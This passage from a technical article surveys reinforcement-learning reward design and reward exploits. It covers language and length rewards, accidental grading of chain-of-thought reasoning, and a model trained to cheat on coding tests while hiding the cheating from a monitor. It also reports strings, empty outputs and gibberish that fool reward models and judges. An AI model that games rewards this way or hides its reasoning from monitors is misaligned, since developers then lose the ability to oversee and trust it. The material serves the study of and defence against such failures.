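DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward directly to the other rewards and tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the small loss because people prefer the more readable text (*DeepSeek-R1*).

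Even a small language reward can have a large effect in GRPO, which divides each output's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose all 16 outputs for a question are correct and equal in format, but one contains 1% Chinese words. Its reward is 0.01 lower than the others', but its advantage is −3.87, while each of the others gets +0.26. The language reward therefore keeps training the model to stay in one language, even on questions it always solves.

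Mistral gives an output an extra 0.1 reward only if the fastText detector identifies the same language in the problem, the reasoning and the answer, after a program removes formulas and code. Correct formatting also earns 0.1, and a correct answer earns 0.9. Mistral also translated 10% of its English problems into six languages. In early experiments without these measures, outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words.

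The trained model, Magistral Medium, follows the user's language with little mixing. It scored 73.6% on AIME 2024 in English and between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish) in the other six languages. *Magistral* suggests that the restriction on language may explain this gap, but the base model had a similar gap, so the language reward may have done little to lower the scores.

Microsoft uses a third formula, which gives up to 0.5 and subtracts 0.0025 for each non-English word, down to a minimum of zero. The rules differ most for occasional foreign words. For a 5,000-word English chain of thought, the losses would be:

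| Reward | 50 foreign words | 500 foreign words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Mistral | Probably 0 | 0 or 0.1, depending on the detector |
| Microsoft | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Microsoft's rule is the strictest on a few stray words, but after 200 of them, further mixing costs nothing more.

Language mixing was also a stability problem for Microsoft AI. As the length limit rose, foreign words appeared in the reasoning, which coincided with spikes in the mismatch between the sampling and training programs. Microsoft AI found that top-p sampling was similarly effective at preventing single, improbable foreign words. With p at 0.97, the model chooses only among the most probable tokens that together account for 97% of the probability. This changes sampling rather than the reward, so it gives the model no new score to exploit.

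### Limits on length and repetition

Length penalties discourage outputs that grow without need. Mistral's penalty is zero until an output approaches the maximum length, then rises steadily to 0.1. It mainly warns the model of the cutoff. Microsoft's penalty applies at every length and depends on how easy the question is:

penalty = 0.25 × pass rate × (length / maximum length)

If the model solves a question 80% of the time, the penalty for an answer that uses half the allowed length is 0.10. If it solves the question only 10% of the time, the penalty for the same length is 0.0125, so the model can still reason at length on hard problems. Microsoft AI raised the length limit in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and removed the penalty at the last stage.

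Shorter reasoning can be harder to monitor. Bakker and Anwar trained gpt-oss-120b with a length penalty and had another model score its reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage (whether it contains every step needed for the answer). After 200 training steps, the geometric mean of the two scores had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME.

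Penalties for repetition are more specific. In the third of NVIDIA's eight runs, response length jumped because the model kept repeating its answer without stopping. NVIDIA then penalized outputs that did not end properly, and length fell modestly.

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that could use search and image tools for up to 75 turns. They subtracted 0.10 from the reward for repeated phrases that indicated stalled reasoning, and another 0.10 for using up a turn's token budget without acting or giving a correct answer. Neither penalty applied if the final answer was correct, so the reward did not discourage loops in successful outputs.

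The phrase penalty also had no effect on completely wrong answers. It would have lowered a score of 0 to −0.10, but the researchers raised all negative rewards to zero. The penalty therefore lowered the scores of partly correct answers only, for example from 0.30 to 0.20. A separate penalty of 0.10 for repeated searches applied even to correct answers. Tai and colleagues did not measure the effect of each penalty separately.

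### Entropy control and rollback

Tai and colleagues also tried to detect entropy collapse and reverse it. Their rule compares moving averages of entropy and of the answer score. It signals a collapse when, for several checks in a row, entropy has fallen sharply while the score has barely changed. The score condition is there to avoid flagging the normal fall in entropy as a model gets better at a task.

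After a signal, they restore the policy and the optimizer from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. They then raise the entropy bonus coefficient to 0.005 and lower the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015. Unlike a reference reset, this rollback also undoes any drift since that checkpoint.

In the reported run, training resumed from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, KL divergence grew more slowly than in the original continuation, and the model scored 42.3% on a test of visual web research at step 25. This score is hard to compare with others because the test allowed 75 tool turns. Tai and colleagues report 35.7% on the same benchmark with 50 turns. They also changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together in a single short run, so the effect of each is unknown. Rollback also wastes time because it discards some generated outputs, which took about 25 minutes per step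 to produce after step 5.

An entropy bonus can be unreliable. *Magistral* reports that the same bonus let entropy fall when a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics, but made it explode when the training also included code. Mistral instead raised the upper limit of GRPO's clip, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, and kept it between 0.26 and 0.28.

Microsoft adjusted this upper limit automatically to keep entropy near 0.3 nats per token. After each step, the limit rose by 0.25 if entropy was below the target and fell by 0.25 if it was above. The limit could range from 2.5 to 5 times a token's earlier probability, compared with 1.2 times in common GRPO settings. Microsoft found this worked better than a bonus.

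The ordinary clip also leaves one kind of update unbounded. If a token in a wrong output has become 200 times more probable since the model sampled it, the push against it is 200 times the normal size. Microsoft AI traced sudden spikes in update size to cases like this and added an outer limit of 50 on the growth in probability, above which the token no longer affects the update.

Microsoft also reduced the mismatch between its sampling and training programs. Both used the same 16-bit number format, and the training program reused the sampler's choice of subnetworks for each token. The training program also excluded the tokens that top-p sampling had excluded; without this exclusion, training could diverge within a few steps. Microsoft discarded outputs from policies more than 40 updates old. With these measures, collapses that required self-distillation became less frequent, but no experiment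 shows how much each measure contributed.

### When the reward depends on the reasoning

Language rewards and length penalties depend on the chain of thought but not on its meaning. A grader that reads the reasoning is riskier. If it gives a lower score when the reasoning mentions cheating, the policy can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, so the text may look better while revealing less.

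Developers would lose useful evidence if they could no longer read a model's reasoning. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), GPT-4o caught reward exploits in coding tasks much more reliably when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. The small Google training run described earlier shows how that evidence can disappear.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both exposed reasoning to graders by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reviews several cases at Anthropic. A technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. For the earlier Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear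 about whether it wanted to avoid training against the reasoning.

Redwood Research argues that checking the exact input to the reward function in 100 random samples would probably have revealed the larger error. At a rate of 8%, the chance of missing it would be only about 0.02%, but the same check would have about a 99% chance of missing an error in 0.01% of episodes. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in many outputs and checks whether the reward changes.

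Redwood's review of Anthropic's errors praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem. OpenAI later built a system to detect training that graded reasoning and found cases in its own past runs. These affected several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability but cannot rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still aims to avoid grading reasoning because it expects that enough of this pressure would make monitoring less reliable.

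OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on monitorability, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models, but describes a harmful effect that the evidence could miss. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training outputs. If the reasoning in 0.1% of those outputs mentioned a misaligned goal, and the grader lowered the score only for them, it would penalize 15 outputs in a million, or about 80 in a run as large as R1-Zero's,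 which had about 5.3 million outputs. That might be enough to teach the model not to mention the goal without changing its general monitorability. The reviewer puts the probability of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

OpenAI also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. All but one used more affected samples than the training of any released model did. But OpenAI tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and training may suppress rare admissions of misaligned goals at a different rate. OpenAI could test this by inserting such admissions into a model's reasoning and penalizing them at a known, low rate.

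Keeping graders away from the reasoning does not remove all pressure on it. Redwood Research notes that rewards for good final answers can also change how a model reasons, and that new models may learn from the outputs of older ones. It thinks it plausible that either effect was larger than that of OpenAI's accidental grading. A commenter on the review suggests that supervised training on clean, readable reasoning could teach a model to keep its reasoning looking nice even when that reasoning would otherwise have revealed misaligned intentions.

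### Training for informative reasoning

Bakker and Anwar developed a method that makes reasoning more informative without a monitor's feedback. Their reward measures how much a chain of thought helps predict the output that follows it:

reward = (1 / output length) × [log p(output | its own reasoning) − log(average p(output | each reasoning in the group))]

Suppose the model samples four chains of thought for a question. A one-token answer has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 20% after each of the other three. The average is 35%, so the reward is log(0.80/0.35), or 0.83. If the answer were equally probable after all four, the reward would be zero. The method caps the reward for the most informative quarter of the chains, so that training focuses on the rest.

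A model could also raise this reward by inventing a private code. To discourage this, the method limits how far the output after a given chain of thought can move from what the reference model would have produced, which penalizes giving new meanings to old words. But the policy itself computes these probabilities, so a private term it has already learned can be as useful as plain English. The method may therefore preserve vocabulary that has already drifted.

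To test it, Bakker and Anwar first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to cheat on coding tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. They then applied their method with and without the limit.

| Model | Outputs that cheat | Real solutions | Cheating that the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, no limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
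| After, with limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of outputs to about 17%. Most of the drop came from less cheating rather than better detection. The limit also raised the share of real solutions and kept false alarms rare, although the model cheated more often than without it.

The method also recovered some of the monitorability lost to the length penalty. On the science questions, it recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction.

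It also lengthened the reasoning of models that had not been damaged first. With the looser of two limits, gpt-oss-120b's average reasoning on the science questions grew from 71 sentences to 115. On ethical questions, a 20-billion-parameter model's reasoning grew from 33 sentences to 61. Longer reasoning takes more compute to produce and more time to check.

The monitorability failures in these experiments were artificial, and Bakker and Anwar leave open whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. They also have not yet tested whether the gains survive further training. This matters for a long run because an outcome reward would give the model no incentive to keep them.

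## What do searches for reward exploits miss when they accept only fluent text?

Limiting drift does not repair a flawed reward function, so developers sometimes search for flaws before a long run can exploit them. An optimizer repeatedly changes outputs to raise their reward, and a person or another model checks whether the high-scoring outputs deserve their scores. Many searches return only text to which a reference model assigns high probability or that a judge rates as natural. But a policy in a long run can drift into producing text that fails these tests, and exploit a flaw that the search could not have found.

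### Three kinds of fluency limit

A perplexity ceiling rejects any output whose tokens are, on average, too improbable under the reference model. A KL budget applies to a whole policy, which the search trains to earn reward while keeping its divergence from the reference model below a set amount. A fluency judge, which can be a language model or something as simple as a language detector, rejects unnatural outputs.

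Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, apply a limit to every word choice. To find bad responses with high scores, they start from a model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write what people would reject. At each position, the search considers only that model's k most probable next tokens. It picks the one with the highest value of

reward + α × log p

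Here the reward is the score of the text so far, p is the token's probability, and α sets how much fluency counts. The second term is included because choosing by reward alone can make responses incoherent. The search can never choose a token outside the k most probable tokens, however much reward that token would earn.

### Why searches need a limit

An unrestricted search can return strings that no policy would plausibly write. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran an optimizer that could swap any token for any other to raise the score from the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. In a 133-token context, the best input had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under Llama 2-chat. That is about −10 per token, close to the −10.4 from picking each token at random from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000.

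Llama 2-chat would write that string about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts, and R1-Zero's whole run produced only 5.3 million outputs. Even a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, while diverging from the original by about 13 nats.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, make the same argument against gradient-based attacks, which produce strings with a perplexity between 10⁶ and 10⁸. They say "a real RL policy would never sample" such strings.

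Low probability under the starting model is a good reason to ignore strings that get no reward until every token is in place, but a weaker reason to ignore text that a policy can reach in small steps. A token with a surprisal of 12 nats has a probability of about 1 in 163,000. If a training step contains 512 outputs of 10,000 tokens each, the policy samples about five million tokens, so a token with that probability at every position would appear about 30 times per step. If the token tends to appear in successful outputs, training can make it common, and the same can then happen to another token. After thousands of steps, the policy may write text with dozens of such tokens, a combination the starting model would never have produced.

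The probability of a complete output under the starting model is a poor guide to whether a long run can reach it. Whether the intermediate versions also earn reward matters more.

### What a KL penalty permits

A KL penalty doesn't forbid any output that the reference model could write. It sets a price on improbable ones. The price follows from the same optimal policy that explained the effect of reference resets, and a short derivation shows where that policy comes from. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability for output y, π₀(y) the reference model's, and r(y) the reward. The policy maximizes

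Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

and its probabilities must sum to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another gains nothing. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore have the same value, λ, for every output:

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β = λ

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing the formula for output a by the formula for output b removes Z:

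log(π(a) / π(b)) = log(π₀(a) / π₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

Each extra point of reward therefore offsets 1/β nats of improbability. *DeepSeekMath* uses a β of 0.04, which gives 25 nats, and *DeepSeek-R1* uses 0.001, which gives 1,000. These figures are only a rough guide because GRPO rescales rewards.

Longer training also weakens the restriction. A short run stops well before the policy reaches the optimum of the penalized reward, so its outputs show only part of the drift that the penalty permits. Each time the reference model is reset to a more recent policy, the penalty permits further drift from the original model.

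A KL budget can also fail completely. Kwa and colleagues prove this for rewards with a heavy tail, meaning that very high scores become rarer more slowly than any exponential function. Their construction picks a threshold t and raises the policy's chance of scoring above t to c/t, which adds roughly c to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence is about

(c/t) × log((c/t) / q)

where q is the reference model's chance of scoring above t. Suppose c is 10. If q is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, the cost is 0.16 nats for a threshold of 1,000 and 0.0003 nats for a threshold of 1,000,000. If q is e⁻ᵗ, which is a light tail, the cost stays near 10 nats. With a heavy tail, then, a policy can earn an enormous average reward from very rare exploits while remaining almost identical to the reference model.

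Kwa and colleagues' result for light tails is more reassuring. If real quality has no upper limit and the reward's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, lowering β improves the outputs without limit. They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. But they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice, and note that a stronger optimizer might find higher scores. A pass/fail reward cannot have a heavy tail because it never exceeds 1, so the heavy-tail result mainly concerns learned reward models.

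### A worked example of a perplexity ceiling

The numbers in this example are invented. Late in a run, a policy writes a solution in which 95% of the tokens are ordinary and cost 0.5 nats each under the starting model. The other 5% are foreign words and stray symbols that cost 12 nats each. The average cost is

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.075 nats

so the perplexity is e^1.075, or about 2.9. A ceiling of 2 allows only 0.69 nats per token, and the search rejects the text.

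The late policy might assign the rare tokens a loss of 1 nat each, which would make the average loss 0.525 nats per token and the perplexity about 1.7. The same text would then pass a fluency filter that used the late policy to compute perplexity.

Loops, by contrast, pass a perplexity filter. If each repeated token has a surprisal of 0.01 nats under the starting model, the loop's perplexity is 1.01, lower than that of ordinary text. No perplexity ceiling can reject the loop without also rejecting normal writing, so only a length cap or a judge can exclude it.

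The height of the ceiling matters as much as the choice of model. The table also includes a looser ceiling and a rule like Pathmanathan and Huang's, with k set to 50 and the rare tokens assumed to rank below 50th.

| Invented text | Perplexity under the starting model | Ceiling of 2 | Ceiling of 100 | Top 50 tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solution | 1.6 | Passes | Passes | Usually passes |
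| 0.5% rare tokens | 1.7 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 5% rare tokens | 2.9 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Loop | 1.01 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Nearly random tokens | 22,000 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A limit on the average can still allow a few very strange tokens. Under a ceiling of 2, up to about 1.7% of the tokens could contribute 12 nats each. A limit applied to each token would reject a long solution for a single such token. Two searches described as returning fluent text may therefore exclude very different outputs.

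The perplexity of a very short output depends on whether the calculation includes the end marker. Suppose a response consists of an eight-token opening phrase at 0.5 nats per token and then stops. The end marker has a surprisal of 12 nats because the starting model would nearly always continue. The perplexity is 1.6 for the visible words alone and 5.9 with the end marker included. An empty response contains only the end marker, so its perplexity is enormous if the marker is counted and undefined if it isn't.

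### How reward functions score strange text

Searches that accept only fluent text miss some gibberish that reward models score extremely well, as Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) show in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. Their attack trains a language model using GRPO without a KL penalty, but scrambles the model's output before the reward model scores it. In one version, Qwen3-8B writes a response as a sequence of token numbers, which the program decodes with a different model's vocabulary. In the other, the program replaces every token according to a fixed random permutation. Both versions turn fluent responses into gibberish, and training reinforces whatever gibberish scores well.

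The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on a leading benchmark for reward models.

| Text | Average reward | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish, foreign vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, random permutation | 43.78 | 100% |

The winning outputs repeat fragments and mix tokens from several languages, much like the text of some drifted policies. The reward model favours particular strange patterns rather than strangeness in general, since random tokens score badly. Random sampling would almost never find these patterns.

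An ordinary run may not reach these patterns, because its policy starts from readable text and needs a rewarded path to gibberish, whereas scrambling puts the attacking model among gibberish from the first step. We can use the formula for the optimum to estimate roughly when a KL penalty would rule the patterns out. The best gibberish scores about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. If it ran to the attack's limit of 2,048 tokens and was penalized 10 nats per token, the total would be about 20,000 nats. With a β of 0.04, the 26-point advantage offsets only about 660 nats. With a β of 0.001, it offsets about 26,000, so the optimal policy would favor this gibberish over answers like GPT-5's.

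Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found strange outputs without scrambling anything. They trained a policy to earn a high score from the target reward model and a low score from a second one. Its reward was

- R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above the usual score for the prompt
- R₁ − C, otherwise

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's, λ is between 8 and 12, and C is large enough to make the second case always worse. A large gap between the two models suggests that the target has made a mistake.

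Each target had a different weakness. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attack had found a worse response with a higher score in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. Zhang, Huo and colleagues classify this method as limited to readable text, but the gibberish inside long responses suggests that the limit is not strict. The adversary is not rewarded for fluency, so it stays near ordinary text mainly because it started there.

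Language models that grade answers can also accept outputs with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct even though it had the reference answer.

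They then tested ten such responses on a range of judges. On factual and commonsense questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time and a lone colon 49% of the time. GPT-4o accepted them 29% and 5% of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet 1% or less. These strings are ordinary words and punctuation, so a ceiling that covers only the visible text would let most of them through. But KL divergence surged during the collapsed run, as expected if the starting model almost never stops after an opener.

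### Comparing a fluent search with actual training

Li, Wu and Liu come closest to testing what a search limited to fluent text misses, because they ran both a search and reinforcement learning against the same kind of judge. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and outputs "Yes" or "No". Their search generates candidates of one to seven tokens from the judge's next-token probabilities, which keeps perplexity between 1 and 100. It then selects the candidates that change a "No" to a "Yes".

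The search covered six general-purpose judges on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, it found a set of strings that fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions. This measure is generous because it counts a question as a success if any one of up to several hundred strings works. The median success rate of a single string was 30%. At that rate, even ten strings that succeed independently would together fool the judge on about 97% of questions.

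The strings also replaced the whole response. When the researchers added them to a wrong solution instead, the rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

The training experiment used Qwen3-30B as the judge and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the policy, which received none of the strings. In 500 GRPO steps on mathematics problems, the policy produced at least 200 wrongly approved outputs in 5 of 10 runs on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K. Empty outputs made up 88% of those wrongly approved. The search could not have found this exploit because its shortest candidate was one token long.

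The policy did find one family of exploits that the search had also found, text that imitates the labels and instructions of a chat system. It produced over 230 clear cases of this, compared with more than 11,000 empty outputs.

A search can also predict training badly for other judges. General-verifier, a specialized judge, looked the safest because the strings fooled it on less than 4% of questions in every dataset. But all five training runs that used it as the reward collapsed. When a solution was cut off before giving an answer, the judge invented one and then approved the solution. A half-finished solution can be perfectly fluent, but the search's seven-token candidates were too short to resemble one.

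By contrast, the strings fooled Omni-Judge on more than 96% of questions in three of the datasets, yet training against it did not collapse, because the small policy never generated the chat-system text that worked.

These two mismatches come from the search's length limit and the policy's limited exploration, not from perplexity. The mismatches still matter for fluency limits, because any rule about which outputs count as plausible can exclude outputs that the policy later writes. The runs were also short and used small policies, so they provide little evidence about exploits that appear only after thousands of steps.

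The search still helped prevent collapse. Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned the Qwen3-30B judge to reject both the strings it found and realistic wrong answers. None of the 20 runs with this judge collapsed, and the number of wrongly approved empty outputs fell from 11,594 to 74. Training a judge on the exploits a search finds can therefore also close some that the search missed.

### Passing a language check with mixed text

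A language detector is a cheap fluency judge, and a policy can learn to satisfy one without writing readable text. The clearest case involves M-Thinker, a method for training models to reason in the user's language that Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Think Natively*. An output earns −1 if langdetect, an open-source detector, finds any language other than the question's in the reasoning or the answer, or if the format is wrong. Otherwise a wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

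1 + alignment score

DeepSeek-V3 sets the alignment score, between 0 and 1, by comparing the reasoning with one of the model's own correct English solutions.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues report nearly 100% language consistency, but they measured it with langdetect, the same program that supplied the reward. A policy that had learned to exploit langdetect's errors would get the same result.

In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained M-Thinker on Qwen3 base models and found this kind of exploit. In July 2026 they published a solution to a Thai probability problem that switches between Thai, English and Chinese, often within a sentence. langdetect classified the whole text as Thai with a probability of 0.9999995, and the final answer, 202, was correct.

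They suggest that the alignment score encouraged the policy to keep reasoning in English and Chinese, where it was stronger, while using enough Thai to pass the detector. Consistent with this explanation, a simpler reward mostly worked. It had no alignment score and added a small bonus based on the same kind of whole-response check.

Checking the language of each line reveals more of the mixing. When Wang, Liu and colleagues required 80% of a response's lines to be in the question's language, 38.2% of M-Thinker's responses on a multilingual mathematics test were both correct and consistent. When they required 95%, the share fell to 22.9%. For their own method, which rewards consistency line by line, it fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%. The only M-Thinker solution they present in full comes from their own reproduction of a competing method, so there is better evidence that the exploit exists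 than of how often it occurs in the original models.

A policy could exploit a line-by-line reward by packing its English reasoning into one very long line. Wang, Liu and colleagues checked for this. On French questions, the longest line in each response averaged 223 tokens, compared with 178 for a model trained only on correctness. But DeepSeek-V3 detected mixed languages in only 0.7% of those lines, and in at most 1.6% for any of the five languages they tested. The DeepSeek-V3 check matters because langdetect had already failed on mixed text.

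A search that used langdetect to judge fluency would accept the Thai solution, so it could find the exploit. A search with a strict perplexity ceiling would probably reject the solution, because most starting models rarely switch languages within a sentence. That search would then miss the exploit, although it looks more careful.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, describe a related problem in translation between Tibetan and Chinese. Their reward uses a multilingual model to measure how close an output is in meaning to a reference translation, but that model might also give a high score to text that mixes the two languages. They therefore added a check on the output's script. Without it, the policy often mixed the languages.

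The measurements don't clearly show an exploit. With a reward that combined meaning and word overlap, removing the script check lowered the similarity in meaning from 0.62 to 0.23. If the policy had been exploiting the meaning reward, that similarity should have stayed high.

### When the checker reads only the final answer

One reply to these concerns is that strange reasoning cannot get a wrong answer past a rule that checks only the final answer, so searching for gibberish that raises the rule's score is pointless. A rule checked the answer in M-Thinker's Thai solution, and that part of the reward was accurate.

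This reply is right about the checker, but the reward often includes other terms. Any term that scores the reasoning, such as one for style, length or repetition, brings back the problem. M-Thinker's policy, for example, exploited the language check.

The reply also fails if the checker is a language model that reads the full response. All the judges that accepted openers or empty outputs had a reference answer, as did the small model that approved a lone "{" in the run that Huang and colleagues described. Zhao and colleagues found that a judge was much harder to fool when its prompt left out the question. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several judgments, did not reliably help and sometimes made it easier to fool.

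Finally, drift can affect the answer itself. A policy might give several candidate answers where the checker expects one, or use notation that the checker misreads. A fluency limit doesn't work well in a search for these exploits, because answers are often short strings of symbols for which perplexity means little. Developers can instead test the checker directly with malformed, repeated and empty answers.

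### Ways to widen the search

Developers could change the fluency limit or replace part of the search with actual training.

| Change | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let a late checkpoint measure fluency | Text that has become normal for the drifted policy | Needs a long run first, and covers only that run's drift |
| Run several searches with different limits | Text that one limit would wrongly exclude | More outputs for people to check |
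| Collect samples from long runs | Outputs that a policy really wrote | Misses exploits that are still rare |
| Run trials without a KL penalty | Drift under the real reward, with less holding it back | May find exploits that the real run would never reach |

None of the studies above used a late checkpoint to measure fluency. The nearest evidence is Li, Wu and Liu's search on Omni-Judge, where the results depended heavily on which model defined fluent text. When candidates were generated from Omni-Judge's own probabilities, 526 strings changed its verdict, but 491 of them contained the correct answer, and the other 35 each worked on only one question. Strings generated by other models had fooled the same judge on nearly every question in three datasets. Measuring fluency with a late checkpoint could plausibly make a similar difference, but the checkpoint would have to come from a run with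 a similar reward and starting model.

If developers use several limits, they should keep any output that passes at least one, because requiring it to pass all of them would narrow the search. No study here tested this directly, but two results suggest that variety matters more than quantity. Li, Wu and Liu sorted the strings for Omni-Judge into nine kinds and fine-tuned the judge on ten strings that covered all nine. It then accepted only 4% of wrong responses built from new strings. When they instead used the ten most successful strings, regardless of kind, it accepted 98%. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run. Bukharin and colleagues found that about 1,000 adversarial examples worked best for retraining a reward model and that more made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

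Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, then looked for exploits in the outputs. In their artificial setting, where a second reward model stood in for human preferences, only 1.3% of these outputs met their strict definition of an exploit, compared with 100% for the trained adversary. Most of the other outputs were good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

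This is discouraging for the method, but the extended runs lasted only 150 or 240 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and a policy trained for that long could find exploits that these runs had no time to reach. Two rounds of searching with the adversary and retraining also tripled the compute, from 224 GPU-hours for ordinary training to 672, but the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps.

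The attack by Zhang, Huo and colleagues is the only search here that explicitly removed the KL penalty, but it also scrambled the text, so it doesn't show what removing the penalty does alone. A direct test would train on the same reward with and without the penalty and compare the exploits each policy finds.

Any such trial would need several runs, because chance affects which exploits a policy discovers. If 30% of runs collapse, as with the unhardened judge on GSM8K, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the problem. The chance that every run misses it falls to 17% with five runs and 4% with nine.

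Policy size also matters. Against the same Qwen3-30B judge, a 7-billion-parameter policy produced between 96 and 191 wrongly approved outputs in each of three runs, while the small policy averaged 655. The larger policy solved more problems correctly, so it relied less on the exploit. But a small policy can also miss an exploit entirely, as the Omni-Judge runs show. Trials with a small policy can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much a larger one will exploit the judge, and a reliable trial may need nearly as much compute per step as the run it is meant to protect.
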